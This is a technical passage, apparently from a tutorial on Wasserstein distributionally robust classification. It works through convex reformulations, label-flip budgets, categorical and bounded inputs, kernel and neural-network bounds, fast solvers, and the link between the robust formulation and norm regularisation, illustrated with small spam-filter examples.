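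The constraint λ ≥ lip(L)‖w‖* ensures that moving an input never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move, which is λ per unit of distance. Without it, the solver could pick a small λ and report a loss below the true worst case. The objective also includes the term λε, where ε is the adversary's budget, so a larger λ increases the objective.

These constraints are all convex because L(m_i), L(−m_i) and the norm are convex in w. The dual variable λ is multiplied only by the constants ε and κ. If it were multiplied by w, the problem would generally not be convex.

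### What the solver has to handle

The loss and the transport norm together determine the type of program. For the hinge loss the constraints on s_i become three linear inequalities:

s_i ≥ 1 − m_i, s_i ≥ 1 + m_i − κλ, s_i ≥ 0.

An ordinary support vector machine already has the constraints s_i ≥ 1 − m_i and s_i ≥ 0, so protecting against label flips adds one inequality per example.

The norm constraint λ ≥ ‖w‖* uses the dual of the transport norm. If transport cost is the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes in all features), the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and the constraint becomes 2n linear inequalities, λ ≥ w_k and λ ≥ −w_k for each feature k. If transport cost is the ∞-norm (the largest absolute change in any feature), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Writing this constraint directly takes one linear inequality for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, but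 adding n unknowns t_k reduces the number to 2n + 1, with t_k ≥ w_k and t_k ≥ −w_k for each k, and Σ_k t_k ≤ λ. If transport cost is the 2-norm (the Euclidean norm), the result is a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of a vector to be at most a linear expression.

| Loss | 1-norm or ∞-norm transport | 2-norm transport |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Linear program | Second-order cone program |
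| Smooth hinge | Convex program with quadratic constraints | Second-order cone program |
| Logloss | Exponential cone program | Exponential and second-order cones together |

For the smooth hinge loss, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues introduce an adjustable margin z_i and write the loss constraint as

s_i ≥ ½(z_i − m_i)² + t_i, with t_i ≥ 1 − z_i and t_i ≥ 0.

The solver chooses z_i to minimize the ordinary hinge loss at z_i plus a quadratic penalty for moving the margin from m_i to z_i. At m_i = 0.5 the best choice is z_i = 1, where the hinge loss is zero and the penalty is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, which equals the smooth hinge loss at m_i. A second set of constraints of the same kind covers the flipped label.

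For the logloss, the constraint s_i ≥ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) is equivalent to exp(−s_i) + exp(−m_i − s_i) ≤ 1, which bounds a sum of exponentials of linear expressions. Solvers such as MOSEK accept such constraints.

All these programs grow in proportion to N. The hinge program has n + 1 + N unknowns, so 10,000 examples with 100 features give 10,101 unknowns and 30,000 inequalities, plus another 200 for the norm if the transport cost is the 1-norm. The smooth hinge program has five unknowns per example instead of one.

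### Training on the four examples

As an example, we train a classifier on the four-point data set (2, +1), (0.5, +1), (−1, −1) and (0.5, −1), using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. There is one feature, so w is a single number.

Flipping all of one example has a transport cost of κ/4. When κ is at least 0.4, the budget of 0.1 covers at most one complete flip, and the adversary uses all of it on the change that raises the loss most per unit of budget. For positive w and the values of κ below, that change is flipping part of example 1, which has the largest margin. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss plus 0.1 times the flipping rate of example 1.

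| w | Average loss | Worst case, κ = 1 | Worst case, κ = 0.6 | Worst case, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.958 | 1.025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.167 | 1.3 |

In each column, the worst-case loss is linear between neighbouring rows and keeps rising beyond w = 1.5. Negative weights have an average loss above 1. The smallest entry in each column therefore gives the trained classifier.

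With κ = 1, the optimal solution is w = 1, λ = 3 and s = (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5), and the worst-case loss is 0.8. The constraint λ ≥ |w| is slack because label flips already raise λ to 3.

With κ = 0.5, training returns w = 0, which gives every email a score of zero and so predicts nothing, although any positive w gets three of the four training labels right. This happens because the adversary can now flip 0.1/0.5 = 20% of all labels. A positive w is worthwhile on the original data because the average of y·x is positive, at (2 + 0.5 + 1 − 0.5)/4 = 0.75. Flipping a mass q of example 1 lowers this average by 4q, so flipping a mass of 0.1875 brings it to zero at a transport cost of 0.094, which is within the budget. The hinge loss is never less than 1 minus the margin, so the expected loss of any w under the resulting distribution is at least 1 − w × 0 = 1. The loss of w = 0 is 1 under every distribution,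 so no classifier can do better under this one.

This happens whenever κ is at most 0.1/0.1875, or about 0.53. Between 0.53 and 0.8 the best weight is 0.5, and above 0.8 it is 1. The weights 0.5 and 1 give identical predictions here, so lowering κ doesn't change the filter's decisions until κ reaches about 0.53, where the filter stops working.

The same argument holds for any number of features and any convex loss of the margin. If the adversary has enough budget to make the average of y·x zero, w = 0 is optimal. So a learner who chooses κ should look at the ratio ε/κ, the largest share of labels the adversary can flip. A ratio of 20% may be far more than the share of labels anyone believes to be wrong.

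### Inputs with known limits

With the hinge loss, the training problem stays convex when the learner restricts the inputs, for example to pixel intensities between 0 and 1. On each linear piece of the loss, the adversary maximises a linear gain minus λ times a distance over a convex set. This problem is concave, and its value can be expressed with a finite number of extra variables.

Suppose the inputs satisfy Cx ≤ d, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of d describe one limit. The program of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gives each example two vectors of non-negative unknowns, p_i and q_i, with one entry per limit:

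s_i ≥ 1 − m_i + p_i·(d − Cx_i), with ‖Cᵀp_i + y_i w‖* ≤ λ

s_i ≥ 1 + m_i + q_i·(d − Cx_i) − κλ, with ‖Cᵀq_i − y_i w‖* ≤ λ

s_i ≥ 0.

The vector d − Cx_i gives the distance of example i from each limit. Setting p_i = q_i = 0 recovers the unrestricted program, so the extra variables p_i and q_i can lower the worst-case loss but cannot raise it.

For pixels, split p_i into u_k for the upper limit of pixel k and v_k for its lower limit. The first line becomes

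s_i ≥ 1 − m_i + Σ_k [u_k(1 − x_ik) + v_k x_ik], with ‖u − v + y_i w‖* ≤ λ.

For an image with label +1 and a pixel with positive weight w_k, the adversary gains by darkening the pixel. If the pixel is already black, then x_ik = 0 and the solver can set v_k = w_k without increasing s_i, which removes the pixel from the norm. If the pixel is white, the same choice adds w_k to s_i. The program therefore penalizes a weight only to the extent that the adversary can move the pixel in the harmful direction.

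We can check the program on the keyword example from the previous section, with x = 2, label +1, w = 1, fixed labels and non-negative inputs. The constraints are s ≥ 1 − 2 + 2v, s ≥ 0 and λ ≥ |1 − v|. For ε below 2, the best choice is v = ½, which keeps s at zero and lowers λ from 1 to ½. The worst-case loss is then ε/2, as before.

Restricting features to realistic values makes the program much larger. With an upper and a lower limit on each of n features, every example adds 4n unknowns. For 10,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, that is about 31 million, compared with fewer than 11,000 unknowns in the unrestricted program.

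The logloss doesn't fit this scheme, because the adversary then maximises a curved convex loss minus a distance, which can have many separate local maxima. These cause no difficulty when inputs can lie anywhere, since it is enough to check whether the adversary gains by moving a point to infinity. They also cause none when the loss is piecewise linear, since the adversary can treat each piece separately. Neither argument works for a curved loss with restricted inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call logistic regression on a closed and bounded input set intractable, though they point to a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra that can still handle it. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, say more cautiously that they know of no finite convex reformulation for such losses.

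### Categorical features

Many data sets contain features that take only a few values, such as the day of the week or whether an email has an attachment. A learner can encode these as numbers and treat them as continuous, but then the adversary may use values that cannot occur. Belbasi and colleagues show this with a single feature that is −1 or +1 and agrees with the label 80% of the time. They drew 10,000 data sets of ten examples and computed the worst-case distribution for w = 1, ε = 0.85 and κ = 1. When they treated the feature as continuous, the worst-case distribution put an average of about 6% of its mass on impossible values, between 1.5 and 7.5 in absolute size. As the radius grows, the worst-case loss for the continuous feature increases without limit, whereas for a feature that can only be −1 or +1 it stops at 2.

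Respecting the categories means that the adversary pays a cost c for each category it changes and must land on a real combination. Let z be a combination of categories, D_i(z) the number of categories in which it differs from example i, and m_i(z) the margin that example i would have with z in place of its own categories. The program needs the constraints

s_i ≥ L(m_i(z)) − λc D_i(z) and s_i ≥ L(−m_i(z)) − κλ − λc D_i(z)

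for every z. With 20 yes/no features there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations per example, and a thousand examples would need some two billion constraints.

Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem for the logloss in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, and Belbasi and colleagues extended the approach to other convex losses. Their cutting-plane method solves the program with only a few of the constraints, finds the constraints that the solution violates most, adds them and solves again. The optimal value of each reduced program is a lower bound on that of the full program. Raising each s_i until no constraint is violated gives an upper bound, and the method stops when the two bounds meet.

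Sorting the features by how much changing each one would hurt the margin is enough to find the most violated constraint. Every change of category adds the same amount to the transport distance, so for a given number of changes the adversary picks those that shift the margin furthest in the harmful direction. Suppose switching three yes/no features would lower an email's margin by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. If the label stays the same, the only candidates are no switch, the first, the first two, and all three, which is four combinations instead of eight. With 20 yes/no features, there are 21 candidates instead of about a million. A similar sorted list covers the flipped label.

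Because this search is fast, a classical result about the ellipsoid method implies that the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method is too slow to be useful. The cutting-plane method could in theory need exponentially many rounds, but in practice it needs few. Belbasi and colleagues timed it against an equivalent program of polynomial size, which lets each categorical feature vary continuously between its permitted values. They used 2,500 examples with 30 features, three quarters of them categorical with four values each. For the hinge loss, the median time was 1.2 seconds with cutting planes and 147 seconds with the equivalent program. For the logloss, the cutting-plane method took 1.9 seconds. The other program needs a piecewise-linear approximation of the logloss, and even with only five pieces it failed to finish within an hour on more than half of the data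 sets.

These results also make the conclusion about the logloss with bounded inputs less negative. Belbasi and colleagues prove that the categorical problem has the same solutions as its continuous counterpart with bounded inputs. For binary features and an additive transport cost, that counterpart is logistic regression on the box [0, 1]ⁿ with 1-norm transport and all training examples at the corners.

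The sorting idea seems to work for grey pixels too. Under the 1-norm, moving any pixel by one unit adds the same transport distance and changes the margin by |w_k|, so the adversary uses the pixels with the largest weights first. Since the loss is convex, either leaving a pixel alone or moving it to its limit is at least as good as stopping partway. That leaves n + 1 candidate images for each label, which a cutting-plane method should be able to handle. Calling this case intractable is therefore too strong, although no compact program is known.

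### Curved decision boundaries

A linear rule has a flat boundary. Kernel methods produce curved ones by mapping each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space of very high, possibly infinite, dimension and using a linear rule there. The learner computes only the kernel k(x, x'), the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x'), and never Φ(x) itself. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x'‖²), which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones.

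Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the robust program carries over to kernel classifiers when the transport norm is Euclidean. An optimal rule has the form h(x) = Σ_j β_j k(x, x_j), with one coefficient β_j per training example, so the search over an infinite-dimensional space reduces to a search over N coefficients. The program has the same form as before, except that the margin becomes m_i = y_i h(x_i) and ‖w‖* becomes √(βᵀKβ), where K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training examples. The number of unknowns still grows linearly with N, but K has N² entries, or 100 million for 10,000 examples.

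This program does not solve the original problem exactly, because its adversary moves mass in the high-dimensional space, where most points are not the image Φ(x) of any input. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues therefore use its optimal value as an upper bound. The bound holds if the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x') is at most g(‖x − x'‖) for a suitable concave function g and the kernel program uses radius g(ε) in place of the original radius ε. For the Gaussian kernel, g multiplies the radius by √(2γ) or 1, whichever is larger. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 or more has no such g unless the inputs are bounded.

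The bound can be loose. Under the Gaussian kernel, every image Φ(x) has length 1, so no two images are more than √2 apart, and the score h(x) of a real input is at most √(βᵀKβ) in absolute value. The hinge loss on real inputs is therefore at most 1 + √(βᵀKβ), whatever the adversary's budget ε. But the adversary in the kernel program can move mass arbitrarily far in feature space, and the program's worst-case loss keeps growing with ε.

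The number that λ has to exceed can be hard to compute when the loss is not a function of a single linear score. That number is the steepest slope of the loss over the input space, which for a linear rule is lip(L)‖w‖*. For the convex function |a_1·x| + … + |a_K·x|, the steepest slope is the length of the longest of the 2^K vectors ±a_1 ± … ± a_K. Finding the longest vector in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

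Neural networks are worse off. A network alternates linear maps, given by weight matrices W_1, …, W_M, with simple nonlinear functions, and computing its exact Lipschitz modulus is NP-hard even with two layers. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues bound it by multiplying the moduli of the layers. With the usual nonlinear functions, which have modulus 1 in the Euclidean norm, the worst-case loss is at most

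average loss + ε · lip(L) · max{ ‖W_1‖ × … × ‖W_M‖, c/κ },

where ‖W_m‖ is the largest factor by which W_m can stretch a vector, and c is the larger of 1 and twice the largest absolute output of any network in the family.

Multiplying the norms of the layers does not account for cancellation between them. For example, a network that computes max{0, x} − max{0, x} always outputs zero, so its true modulus is 0, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, which gives a product of 2. The penalty is easy to evaluate, but training remains non-convex because the average loss of a network is non-convex in its weights. A learner is therefore limited to local methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which are not guaranteed to find the best network.

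### Training on large data sets

General-purpose solvers handle the linear programs and cone programs reliably, but their running time grows faster than the size of the dataset. Li, Huang and So (2019), in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, measured this with YALMIP, a MATLAB modelling tool that passes the problem to an interior-point solver. With 100 features, 1,000 examples took 19 seconds and 10,000 examples took 1,165 seconds, about 60 times as long.

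Their faster method starts from a simpler form of the objective. Under the logloss a flip raises the loss by exactly m_i, so the training problem is

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ_i [ L(m_i) + max{m_i − κλ, 0} ] subject to ‖w‖* ≤ λ.

The best objective value attainable at a given λ is a convex function of λ, so it has a single valley, and a golden-section search can narrow down the best λ by comparing a few values at a time. Li and colleagues prove that the best λ lies between 0 and 0.2785/ε, so for ε = 0.1 the search covers the interval from 0 to 2.785.

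Each trial value of λ requires solving for w, which is difficult because the loss terms all share w. The method gives each example a variable μ_i, a copy of its margin m_i, and requires μ_i = m_i. It then alternates between two easier steps, fitting w to the current copies by least squares within the norm limit and updating each copy separately with a simple formula. After each round, a penalty on the difference between μ_i and m_i pulls the two together. This is a variant of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), and its error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/K.

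For the hinge loss, Li, Chen and So (2020), in *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine*, avoid the search over λ by updating w and λ together. Their methods process a few examples at a time. The first takes a small step that lowers the current examples' terms in the objective, then moves (w, λ) to the nearest point with ‖w‖* ≤ λ. The second exactly solves a small optimisation problem for a single example, with a penalty on distance from the current point. The first is fast at the start and the second is more accurate near the end, so a hybrid method starts with the first and switches to the second.

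Both groups report times for ε = 0.1 and κ = 1. The a9a data set comes from census records and has 32,561 examples with 123 features.

| Loss and transport norm | Data | General solver | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logloss, 1-norm | Synthetic, 10,000 × 100 | 1,165 s | 1.4 s |
| Logloss, 1-norm | a9a | 2,993 s | 7.1 s |
| Hinge, 1-norm | a9a | 156 s | 3.1 s |
| Hinge, 2-norm | a9a | 215 s | 13.1 s |
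| Hinge, 2-norm | ijcnn1 | 380 s | 20.6 s |

The speed-up factors depend on the baseline. In the hinge experiments the general solver was IPOPT, which is built for smooth nonlinear problems. A dedicated linear-programming solver would probably be faster on the 1-norm rows. IPOPT also did not always find the better solution. For the hinge loss with 2-norm transport on a9a, it stopped at an objective of 0.6438, while the incremental method reached 0.6389.

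The 2-norm is also harder to analyze. With the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, the hinge problem is a linear program, so its objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from the set of solutions. Li, Chen and So use this to prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with every pass through the data. With the 2-norm, the constraint's round boundary can break this proportionality. In their two-feature example, a point at distance 0.2 from the solution has an objective only 0.02 above the minimum, and a point at distance 0.02 has one only 0.0002 above it. Without an extra regularity condition, they can guarantee only that the error after k passes falls like 1/√k.

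These algorithms still rely on the finite convex program. When no such program exists, a learner could replace the input space with a grid, but a grid with ten values for each of 20 features has 10²⁰ points. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) instead changes the distance by adding an entropy term to the transport cost. Related methods keep the Wasserstein ball and smooth the adversary's problem. In the dual formula, each example contributes the largest surplus over all destinations. Smoothing replaces this maximum with a soft maximum, the logarithm of an average of exponentials over random destinations. A learner can then estimate gradients by sampling, without a convex reformulation.

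A soft maximum of this kind is never larger than the true maximum, so the smoothed value can fall below the worst-case loss and is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The gap depends on the amount of smoothing and on where the random destinations lie.

*A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) applies smoothing to Wasserstein problems that are nonconvex for the learner and nonconcave for the adversary, as is typical with neural networks. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, combine smoothing with constraints on the decision, such as a cap on the total weight. They use a stochastic Frank–Wolfe method, which at each step minimises a linear function over the permitted set and moves part of the way towards the minimiser. The iterates stay in the set, so the method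 needs no projection.

Two Python libraries let most users train these classifiers without writing the program themselves. The skwdro library, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, handles only Wasserstein balls and follows scikit-learn's conventions. It uses entropic smoothing, so its results approximate those of the exact program. The dro library, from 2025, also covers other families of distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler balls. For a linear rule with up to a few thousand examples and unrestricted inputs, a general convex solver is still a simple choice and solves the exact problem.

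## The link with norm regularisation

When labels cannot change and inputs can lie anywhere, the worst-case loss of a classifier is its average loss plus ε · lip(L)‖w‖*. Training then means solving

minimise over w: (1/N) Σ_i L(m_i) + ε · lip(L)‖w‖*.

This is ordinary regularisation with a norm penalty. Since lip(L) = 1 for all three standard losses, the radius ε is the penalty weight. The transport norm decides which penalty appears:

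| Transport norm | Penalty on w | Cheapest way to lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm | Sum of the absolute weights (1-norm) | Change every feature by the same amount |
| 2-norm | Euclidean length (2-norm) | Move the input in the direction opposite to w |
| 1-norm | Largest absolute weight (∞-norm) | Change only the feature with the largest weight |

Suppose two words always occur together in the training emails, so that w = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.5) give every email the same score. Under 1-norm transport, splitting the weight halves the penalty from 1 to 0.5, because the adversary needs twice as much total change to the words to shift the score by the same amount. Under ∞-norm transport, only the largest change counts, so the adversary can change the second word as well without increasing the transport distance, and the penalty is 1 either way. Spreading weight over extra features then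 doesn't reduce the penalty, which fits the 1-norm penalty's reputation for producing rules that use few features.

The transport cost can also weight features differently. If it is max_k c_k|δ_k|, where δ_k is the change in feature k, the penalty becomes Σ_k |w_k|/c_k, so features with a larger c_k are penalised less. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation σ_k before training, a routine step, is equivalent to setting c_k = 1/σ_k. An infinite c_k removes the penalty on w_k, so a constant feature that cannot be changed gives the rule an unpenalised intercept.

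### When the penalty wipes out the classifier

The four-point data set from the earlier sections shows the effect of increasing the radius ε. With κ = ∞, the training objective is the average hinge loss plus ε|w|. The objective is linear between the weights shown and rises beyond w = 1.

| ε | Objective at w = 0 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 1 | Trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.6 | 1 |
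| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Anything from 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | Anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 0 |

So the trained weight is 1 for ε between 0 and 0.25, then 0.5 up to 0.75, and 0 from there on.

The radius at which the classifier disappears has a simple formula for any convex loss that is differentiable at 0. Let a = (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i be the mean of the inputs after multiplying each by its label. A convex function lies above its tangent, so L(z) ≥ L(0) + L'(0)z, and averaging over the examples gives T(w) ≥ L(0) + L'(0) w·a. Since L'(0) is not positive and w·a ≤ ‖w‖*‖a‖,

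T(w) + ε · lip(L)‖w‖* ≥ L(0) + (ε · lip(L) − |L'(0)| · ‖a‖) ‖w‖*.

If the bracket is zero or positive, no w does better than w = 0, whose objective is L(0). If it is negative, a short step in the direction that maximises w·a lowers the objective. Hence w = 0 is optimal exactly when

ε · lip(L) ≥ |L'(0)| · ‖a‖.

The hinge loss and the smooth hinge loss have slope −1 at zero, so their threshold is ‖a‖. The logloss has slope −½ at zero, so its threshold is ‖a‖/2. In the four-point data a = 0.75, so the weights become zero at ε = 0.75 for support vector machines and at ε = 0.375 for logistic regression, and there is no reason to try a larger radius.

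With a budget of 0.75, the adversary can move every input by 0.75 against its label. Examples 1 and 4 then sit at 1.25, and examples 2 and 3 at −0.25. Each location holds one spam and one legitimate email, so no rule does better than chance on this distribution. With the logloss, the best weight reaches zero at a smaller budget, because a small weight reduces the loss by only half a unit per unit of margin, while the adversary can move a little mass far away, where the slope of the loss is almost 1.

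### The squared penalty of the usual support vector machine

Most support vector machine software minimises the average hinge loss plus c‖w‖₂². No Wasserstein ball with fixed labels produces this objective directly, because the worst-case loss exceeds the average by at most ε · lip(L)‖w‖*. This bound grows in proportion to the length of w, so c‖w‖₂² exceeds it once w is long enough.

The two penalties nevertheless give the same classifiers. Let ŵ be a non-zero solution with the penalty ε‖w‖₂. At ŵ this penalty has gradient εŵ/‖ŵ‖₂, and the squared penalty has gradient 2cŵ. The gradients are equal if c = ε/(2‖ŵ‖₂). Both objectives are convex, so ŵ then minimises one exactly when it minimises the other. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit this equivalence to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, and state that every radius has a matching c.

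That statement needs an exception at w = 0. The squared penalty is flat there, so the optimal w is nonzero whenever moving away from zero reduces the average loss at even a small rate. In the four-point data, the squared penalty gives w = 1 up to c = 0.125. The weight then falls gradually to 0.5 at c = 0.25, stays there until c = 0.75, and shrinks as 0.375/c without reaching zero. The norm penalty gives intermediate weights only at the two radii where it has ties.

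The matching c depends on ‖ŵ‖₂, and therefore on the data. A learner who tries many values of c and keeps the best one loses nothing by using the squared penalty, but converting a particular radius to c requires solving the robust problem first.

### Moving whole examples

The norm penalty also arises from classical robust optimisation, whose adversary moves whole training inputs within the same average budget ε. This adversary matches the Wasserstein adversary if, for every w, some example sits where the loss has its steepest slope. If example k is such a point, the adversary can move it a distance Nε in the most harmful direction and leave the other examples alone. A convex, non-increasing loss does not get flatter as the margin falls, so the loss of example k rises by Nε · lip(L)‖w‖*. The average loss therefore rises by ε · lip(L)‖w‖*, which is the most that any adversary with this budget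 can achieve.

With the hinge loss, the condition fails if a linear rule separates the training data. Take the two examples (2, +1) and (−2, −1) with ε = 0.1. The classical adversary can move one of them by 0.2, so every w of at least 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 keeps both margins at 1 or more. All of these weights have a worst-case loss of zero and therefore solve the classical robust problem. The norm-penalised problem has a single solution, w = 0.5.

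The logloss never meets the condition, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out, but in practice the shortfall is small. The logloss is never less than −z, so moving an example with margin m a distance Nε raises the average loss by at least ε‖w‖* − log(1 + e^m)/N. If at least one training example is misclassified, the two worst cases differ by at most 0.69/N, which is less than 0.001 for a thousand emails. With many examples, the equivalence therefore holds approximately even when the condition for exact equivalence fails.

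### Other losses

For type-1 balls with fixed labels, the penalty formula is exact if an adversary can make the loss rise almost as fast as its Lipschitz modulus allows by moving a point far enough. Convexity guarantees this but is not necessary. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, derive exact penalties without it. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, show that it is enough to have a starting point and a sequence of directions along which the long-run growth rate approaches the Lipschitz modulus. They prove that this condition is also necessary if the loss coincides with a convex function outside some bounded region. A loss with a flat stretch in the middle can therefore satisfy the condition.

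The norm-penalty formula does not hold for a capped hinge loss, min{1, max{0, 1 − z}}. This loss is sometimes preferred because a single outlier can add at most 1 to the total. Its steepest slope is 1, but it stops rising once the margin z falls to 0. Suppose there is one example, with margin 2 and ‖w‖* = 1. The adversary does best by moving mass a distance of 2, which raises the loss on that mass from 0 to 1. The worst-case loss is therefore ε/2 for radii ε up to 2, whereas the penalty formula would give ε.

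Chu, Lin and Toh (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Its Tractable Regularization Formulation*, use a weakened Lipschitz property to derive upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and sufficient conditions for this loss to equal the regularised loss. Their results cover classification, regression and measures of risk. They also give explicit distributions that nearly attain the worst-case loss.

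### Balls of higher order

For a distance of type p > 1, the exact penalty is much rarer. A type-p ball lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, so average loss plus ε · lip(L)‖w‖* is still an upper bound. But sending a little mass very far would now take the distribution outside the ball. To reach the bound, the adversary has to move all the mass by about ε, and the loss must have its full slope at every example.

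Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the only convex losses that pass this test for every data set and radius are straight lines and absolute values C|z − m| + b. Neither is much use for classification. An absolute value penalises correct predictions that are too confident. With a straight line, the objective is a constant plus C(ε‖w‖* − w·a), so training either returns w = 0 or pushes the weights to infinity.

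A different formula covers losses raised to the power p. For the squared hinge loss and a type-2 ball, Wu and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is

( √(average squared hinge loss) + ε‖w‖* )².

In the four-point data with w = 1 and ε = 0.1, the average squared loss is 0.625, its root is 0.791, and the worst case is 0.891² = 0.793. The adversary reaches the worst case by moving examples 2 and 4 by 0.063 and 0.190, in proportion to their hinge losses. Expanding the square gives a term ε²‖w‖*², but also a cross term that depends on the data, so this is not the usual support vector machine. Wu and colleagues also prove that only four families of non-negative, Lipschitz convex functions admit a formula of this kind, and that these include the hinge but not the logloss.

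*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) studies regression models that predict a chosen percentile of an outcome, using a loss with different slopes for predictions that are too high and too low. For p > 1, an additive norm penalty appears only after the learner optimises the intercept, and no other convex loss has this property.

When no exact formula exists, there is often an approximate one. Gao and colleagues show that, for smooth losses and a small radius, the worst case is close to the average loss plus ε times the root mean square (type 2) or the mean (type ∞) of the loss's slopes at the training inputs. For a linear rule, the slope at example i is |L'(m_i)| · ‖w‖*. With the logloss and w = 1, the four margins 2, 0.5, 1 and −0.5 have slopes of 0.12, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.62. The penalty is about 0.39ε for type 2 and 0.35ε for type ∞, compared with exactly ε for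 type 1. For types 2 and ∞, the penalty shrinks as the classifier fits the data better.

### Is it only regularisation under another name?

With κ = ∞ and unrestricted inputs, the robust learner solves the same problem as the learner with a norm penalty and gets the same classifier. A sceptic can therefore say that the method is an elaborate derivation of something statisticians already had.

One reply is that κ need not be infinite. With κ = ∞, every distribution in the ball has exactly the same share of spam as the training data, and every training label is assumed to be correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues argue that these assumptions are untenable in most applications, and that norm regularisation makes them implicitly.

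A finite κ can lead to a classifier that no penalty weight produces. Consider three emails with two features, the hinge loss and ∞-norm transport:

| Email | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the norm penalty, feature 2 gets zero weight, however large or small the penalty. Replacing any weight t on feature 2 with t/1.1 on feature 1 leaves the margins of emails 2 and 3 unchanged, raises that of email 1 and lowers the penalty. At ε = 0.1 the solution is w = (0.91, 0). With κ = 1 and the same radius, the solution is w = (0, 1). The first rule gives email 1 a margin of 3.64, so its loss would be 4.64 if its label were wrong, and the worst-case loss is 0.46. The second rule gives every email a margin of 1, and the worst-case loss is 0.2. The two rules classify a new email with features (1, −1) differently.

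Flipping a label raises the loss by at most 2 · lip(L) · m_i, and m_i is at most ‖w‖*‖x_i‖. So if κ is at least twice the largest ‖x_i‖, flipping is never better than shifting, whatever w is, and the problem reduces to the norm-penalised one. For the logloss, κ only needs to be at least the largest ‖x_i‖.

Limits on the inputs can also break the equivalence with norm regularisation, depending on the norm. Under ∞-norm transport, the adversary must be able to change all pixels of an image at once to reach the full penalty. If every image has some pixels with non-zero weight that are already at their limit in the direction that raises the loss, the worst-case loss is strictly below the norm-penalised one. Under 1-norm transport, the adversary needs to change only one pixel, so the limits make no difference for small radii if a misclassified image has room to change its most heavily weighted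 pixel in that direction.

The link also fails for categorical features. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1, agrees with the label, and has weight w ≥ 1. Flipping it covers a distance of 2 and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1 + w, a rate of (1 + w)/2 per unit of distance. At w = 2 this rate is 1.5, whereas the norm penalty has a rate of 2.

The equivalence rarely holds for nonlinear rules. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) notes that it generally fails for flexible regression models. For classifiers with fixed labels, Huang and colleagues study a stronger property, an exact reduction to a one-dimensional problem that holds for a wide class of risk measures. It requires that, from any input, there are moves of every length that raise the score at the maximum rate and others that lower it at that rate. Only linear scores satisfy this under the Euclidean norm,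 but some nonlinear scores also do under the 1-norm, such as x_1 + sin(x_2), because changing x_1 alone always achieves the maximum rate.

The last reply is that the radius is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. A penalty weight of 0.1 has no obvious meaning, while a radius of 0.1 is an average displacement in the units of the inputs, which a learner can compare with measurement error or with past changes in the mix of emails. This helps a learner who sets the radius by such a comparison, but not one who tries twenty values and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data, since the penalty alone would have given the same classifier.

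So the sceptic is right about the common case of a linear rule, a type-1 ball, unrestricted inputs and a large κ. In that case the robust classifier cannot be more accurate than a norm-penalised classifier with the same penalty weight. A modest κ may be large enough. If every feature lies between −1 and 1 and the transport norm is the ∞-norm, no input has norm greater than 1, and robust logistic regression with κ = 1 is exactly logistic regression with a 1-norm penalty.

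## Choosing the radius, and what it guarantees on new data

The robust classifier is usually an ordinary norm-penalised one, so much of the value of the Wasserstein formulation is that it gives ε a meaning. If ε is large enough, the worst-case loss computed in training is an upper bound on the expected loss on future emails. The required ε varies enormously depending on the argument used to derive it.

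### A ball that contains the true distribution

Fix a small number η, such as 0.05, and suppose that the ball contains P for at least a share 1 − η of the training sets that P might produce. Whenever it does, the worst-case loss is at least R(w) for every w at once, including the trained weight vector ŵ. If Ĵ is the smallest worst-case loss, then

R(ŵ) ≤ Ĵ with probability at least 1 − η.

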